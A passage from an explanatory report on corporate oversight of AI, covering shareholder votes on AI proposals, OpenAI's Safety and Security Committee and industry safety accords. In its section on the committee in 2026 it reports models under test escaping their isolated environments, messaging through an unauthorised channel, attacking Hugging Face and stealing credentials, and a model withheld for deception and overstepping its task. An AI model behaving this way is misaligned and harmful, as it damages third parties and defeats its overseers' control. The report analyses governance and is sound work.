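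Even if every other shareholder who voted had supported the proposal, it would have received only 31% of the vote. Outside investors can't change the share structure by vote either, because the founders' extra votes count on that question too. In 2026, a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote received 31.1% of votes, which *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates was about 96% of the votes outside Class B.

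Founder control does not explain all the defeats. At Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of votes, Arjuna's 2024 proposal won 17.6% of all votes and 45.7% of independent votes. At the same ratio, Trillium's charter proposal would have won about 19% of independent votes. Most outside investors who were willing to ask for a report did not want to tell the board how to organise its committees.

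### Results since 2024

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The number of proposals grew over the same period and passed ten for the first time in 2026.

Part of the fall reflects a wider loss of interest in social and environmental proposals. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025), an ISS analysis, found that support for AI proposals had mostly fallen less than support for other social and environmental proposals. ISS defined AI proposals broadly and included many that were filed at AI companies but do not mention AI.

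The mix of proposals also changed. For example, a 2026 request for a report on water use and AI won only 1.5% of the vote at Alphabet. Comparing similar requests at the same company is a better way to judge how support changed.

| Request at Alphabet | Earlier vote | 2026 vote | 2026 vote without Class B (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 7.4% (2024) | 3.7% | 11.5% |
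| Report on or assess AI misinformation | 17.6% (2024) | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on the data used to train AI | 12.3% (2025) | 12.2% | 37.6% |

Support for the first two roughly halved in two years, although the wording and the proponents changed. Support for the third, which the conservative National Legal and Policy Center proposed, held steady at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta, from 9.9% to 10.2%. The proposal concerns the improper use of outside data. AI companies already face lawsuits over this, so investors can easily see how such use might cost them money.

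Proposals about the board's structure received the least support. These included the charter amendment at Alphabet and a proposal at Amazon for an AI advisory council focused on workers, which won 0.001% of the vote. Glass Lewis infers that investors hesitate to override a board unless the proponent has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some may have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee.

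### What proxy advisers and large investors want

Investors support board oversight of AI more in general terms than in their votes. Morrison (2026), in *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, cites a 2024 Glass Lewis survey in which 65% of US investors wanted companies to disclose the board's role in overseeing AI. Nearly half wanted the responsibility written into a charter or similar document. Mishra reports that investors managing more than $8.5 trillion belonged to a coalition on ethical AI that issued a statement in February 2024. The gap may arise because many investors favour good oversight in principle but trust each board to arrange it. A survey may also count small and large funds equally, whereas votes depend on the number of shares.

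BlackRock and Vanguard, the largest fund managers, together held 6.1% of Meta's voting power in 2024, about a sixth of the votes that Zuckerberg did not control. Proponents would find it hard to win a majority of outside votes if both opposed them.

Many investors also consult the two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that vote results differed sharply depending on what ISS recommended, though ISS may favour proposals that investors would have supported anyway. Glass Lewis does not automatically back proposals on AI oversight. In 2025 it advised Amazon's investors to reject the AFL-CIO's request for an outside assessment and to re-elect every director (Glass Lewis, 2025).

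Under guidelines introduced for 2025, Glass Lewis may recommend votes against the responsible directors if poor oversight or management of AI has materially harmed shareholders. A charter that assigns AI oversight to a named committee helps investors identify those directors. But Glass Lewis generally does not judge directors on AI oversight before such harm occurs, and its policy, like the Caremark duty, covers harm to the public only to the extent that shareholders also suffer.

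No director has yet clearly lost support over AI. At Alphabet in 2026, the three members of the new Risk and Compliance Committee each won between 94% and 99% of the vote, and long-serving directors faced the most opposition. Five investor and advocacy groups campaigned that year against four Amazon directors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng. But PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* shows that the groups objected to the company's exclusion of shareholder proposals, not its oversight of AI.

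### Easier exclusion

Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal would usually ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", an assurance that the staff would not recommend action against the company if it did. The staff could refuse, which gave proponents some protection. In 2025 a new staff bulletin contributed to a sharp drop in social and environmental proposals on ballots, though Mishra found no drop in AI proposals. For the 2026 season the staff largely stopped reviewing these requests and left companies to decide for themselves whether to leave proposals out.

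In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, the proponents withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice that it would exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet gave one such notice that year, and Meta gave none. Ballotpedia reports that Glass Lewis found companies across the market excluded significantly fewer proposals than before.

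Companies excluded fewer proposals, but proponents also filed fewer, so the drop in exclusions does not show that proponents are better off. Submissions on all subjects fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Some proponents may have expected companies to exclude their proposals, and others may have thought they had little chance of winning. The SEC announced the change for that season only, and companies that used their new freedom risked a backlash. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) advises boards to base any exclusion on clear legal precedent and to talk to the proponents first.

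Low support can also keep a proposal off later ballots. SEC rules let a company exclude a repeated proposal that won too few votes the last time, and the lowest threshold is 5%. The request to put AI in Alphabet's audit committee charter received 3.73%, below that threshold, even though it won an estimated 11.5% of the votes outside Class B. The founders' votes can therefore defeat a proposal and help the company exclude it later.

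Proponents may soon have to persuade investors one at a time. In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single set of house recommendations and would help clients apply their own voting policies instead. That could hurt small proponents, who can explain their case to one adviser more easily than to hundreds of funds, but it could also help them with investors whose own policies set stricter standards for boards on AI than Glass Lewis does.

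## Could a board committee restrain a frontier AI developer?

Shareholders have won little influence over how boards oversee AI, so a committee that can restrain a frontier AI developer has to get its authority from another source. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best available test of whether a committee can do this, because it can halt the release of a model. Much of its authority now rests on agreements with two state attorneys general.

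### Three lines of defence

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposes dividing risk management among three groups, as many other industries already do. The teams that build and release models manage the risks they create. Separate risk and compliance teams advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal audit tests whether the arrangement works and reports its findings directly to the board, where a risk committee can consider them.

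Without internal audit, directors learn about safety mainly from the managers who want to release a model. Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that this is especially risky with frontier models, because dangerous capabilities can appear unnoticed and a developer can't easily prevent harm after release. Internal auditors could also take reports from whistleblowers. He admits that audits slow the company down, that senior managers can gain too much influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. He calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be enough.

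In 2023 Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 of the 92 they invited responded. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what developers should do, including statements in favour of internal audit and a board risk committee. Support was strongest for direct checks on models, with 98% agreeing that developers should assess risks before release and let third parties audit their models. The survey recorded what experts favoured a year before OpenAI created its committee, so it can't be used to judge whether such committees work.

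### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024. Less than ten days earlier, the company had dissolved Superalignment, its team for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). OpenAI named four directors to lead the committee, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and added five of its technical leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company they were supposed to oversee, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

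In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent, and Altman left. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed its concerns.

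A year later OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan because they supervise charities, and both set conditions for not objecting. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) cover the committee in some detail:

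- it stays with the Foundation and does not move to the company;
- it can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release;
- its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and see what its directors see;
- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

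OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025) that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But they also brought in an outside enforcer, whereas previously the board could have withdrawn those powers without telling anyone.

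In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, stay off that board.

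### Following one release through the committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by the company's leadership. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to release the model and can do so without the panel.

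The committee can review that decision and require reports from the company's leaders. If it is not satisfied, it can demand more safeguards or halt the release. It isn't clear whether the committee must approve every release in advance, because OpenAI has not published the contract that sets out the approval right. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that outsiders don't know which decisions OpenAI counts as matters of safety and security.

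The agreements give the company's board no power to overrule the committee. The Foundation's board is a greater threat because the committee is part of it, and a majority of the Foundation's directors could presumably replace the committee's members or narrow their powers. The directors would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but would not need the state's consent. Most of these directors also oversee the business as members of the company's board.

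### The committee in 2026

For a long time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever used its powers. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic named Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

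Kolter has since testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. He reported no pushback from the company. The public still doesn't know which models were delayed or why, but none of the committees described earlier at other large companies has a comparable record.

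A much harder test came in the summer, before any release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents are already exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a test, but advise that there is no need to stop it |
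| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after a patch |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing credentials. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face made the attack public.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. The events in the timeline span 70 days, so a committee that met once a quarter could have missed all of them. The power to halt a release would not have helped either, because the models did the damage during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened earlier if it had known about the warning signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. In August the company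 announced new safeguards and a revision of its framework, and temporarily slowed model training.

The committee also depends on the staff who assess the risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

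In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its task (Jackson 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson treats the cancellation as the company's decision and mentions no role for the committee. The committee may have privately requested the cancellation, or it may have reviewed a decision managers had already made. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety reasons, but it can't be credited to the committee.

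In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed a week earlier, wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they respond to several allegations about their conduct. They deny leaking information to the press and say that their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which they describe as an accident that she reported within minutes. They say she had already asked the IT department to remove the access that made it possible. This is only their side of the dispute, and OpenAI evidently judged their conduct differently.

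They asked OpenAI to give outside auditors the employee-like access that Altman had promised in September, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, if they make other employees afraid to speak, the committee loses a source of information that does not pass through management.

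In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and wants the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee has shown little so far. Kolter testified in court, but outsiders can't check what the delays achieved.

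### Other developers

OpenAI has put far more about board oversight in writing than most of its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only three companies scored above 10% for oversight by a board risk committee, including OpenAI at 90% and Anthropic at 25%. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which Schuett's design depends on.

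These scores measure what companies write down, and their conduct may be better or worse. OpenAI earned its 90% seven months before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, despite its low mark for board oversight.

A safety framework also leaves out much of how a company is governed. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and according to Fortune's account of the filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, which should make them less sensitive to the share price. But the founders control just over half of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's powers can be changed by amendment. Choosing directors is also a slow way to influence safety, whereas OpenAI's committee can act on a single release. Alphabet and Meta have committees with broader duties and no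 disclosed power to stop a model.

### The White House accord and the EU code

The six signatories of the White House accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they promised:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
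2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

This closely resembles Schuett's design, with an external auditor added. But as Mascellino describes the layers, none of them gives the committee the power to stop a release or a training run.

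The accord originally had no deadlines. In December 2026 the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to meet by that January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The committees may therefore first meet before there is an audit to discuss.

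The accord is not enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal force behind it. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Signatories must make clear who oversees severe risks, who manages them and who checks the work. They can assign oversight to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.

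| Arrangement | What it provides for | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements | A Foundation committee that can halt releases | The attorneys general; California can go to court |
| White House accord | An independent board committee that receives reports | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Clear responsibility for oversight, for example in a board committee | EU regulators, through the AI Act |
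| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer follows | The state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The EU's flexibility has a drawback. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland oversees these risks for EU purposes, and the Safety and Security Committee also receives material updates to the framework. Directors of a regional subsidiary seem poorly placed to challenge how the parent company trains its models.

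### How strong are the objections?

The most serious practical objection is that committee members are part-time and depend on managers for information. Kolter's access to the company's board meetings helps, but the company's directors may not know about a problem either. External and internal auditors would help more, if someone has time to follow up on their findings. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company, although it has hired staff for its charitable work. The Foundation could fix this, because the California agreement requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and gives the Foundation's board the final say if they disagree.

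Commercial pressure is harder to remove. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after OpenAI cancelled its release. Rivals may also use any delay to get ahead. Under certain conditions, OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. A committee at one company can do little about this. If all six signatories of the accord had effective committees, caution would put each at less of a disadvantage, but a voluntary accord can't guarantee that.

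Even a well-informed committee that serves only shareholders may approve a dangerous release. Suppose a company worth $200 billion expects to earn $3 billion from a new model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is bad for society. But shareholders can lose at most the company's $200 billion value, so their expected loss is at most $2 billion and the release still looks profitable to them. The Caremark duty does not solve this problem, because it protects the company.

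OpenAI's agreements require directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. This is probably the agreements' most valuable feature, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, has no equivalent. The requirement is hard to enforce, though, because a director can describe a commercial decision as good for the mission. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

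Jackson concludes that no private company should decide whether its own models are safe enough to release, and that governments need the power to assess them. Christiano agrees that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination. But he thinks developers can do a lot in the meantime by slowing down when necessary and publishing evidence about the risks. He joined the committee to help OpenAI do so.
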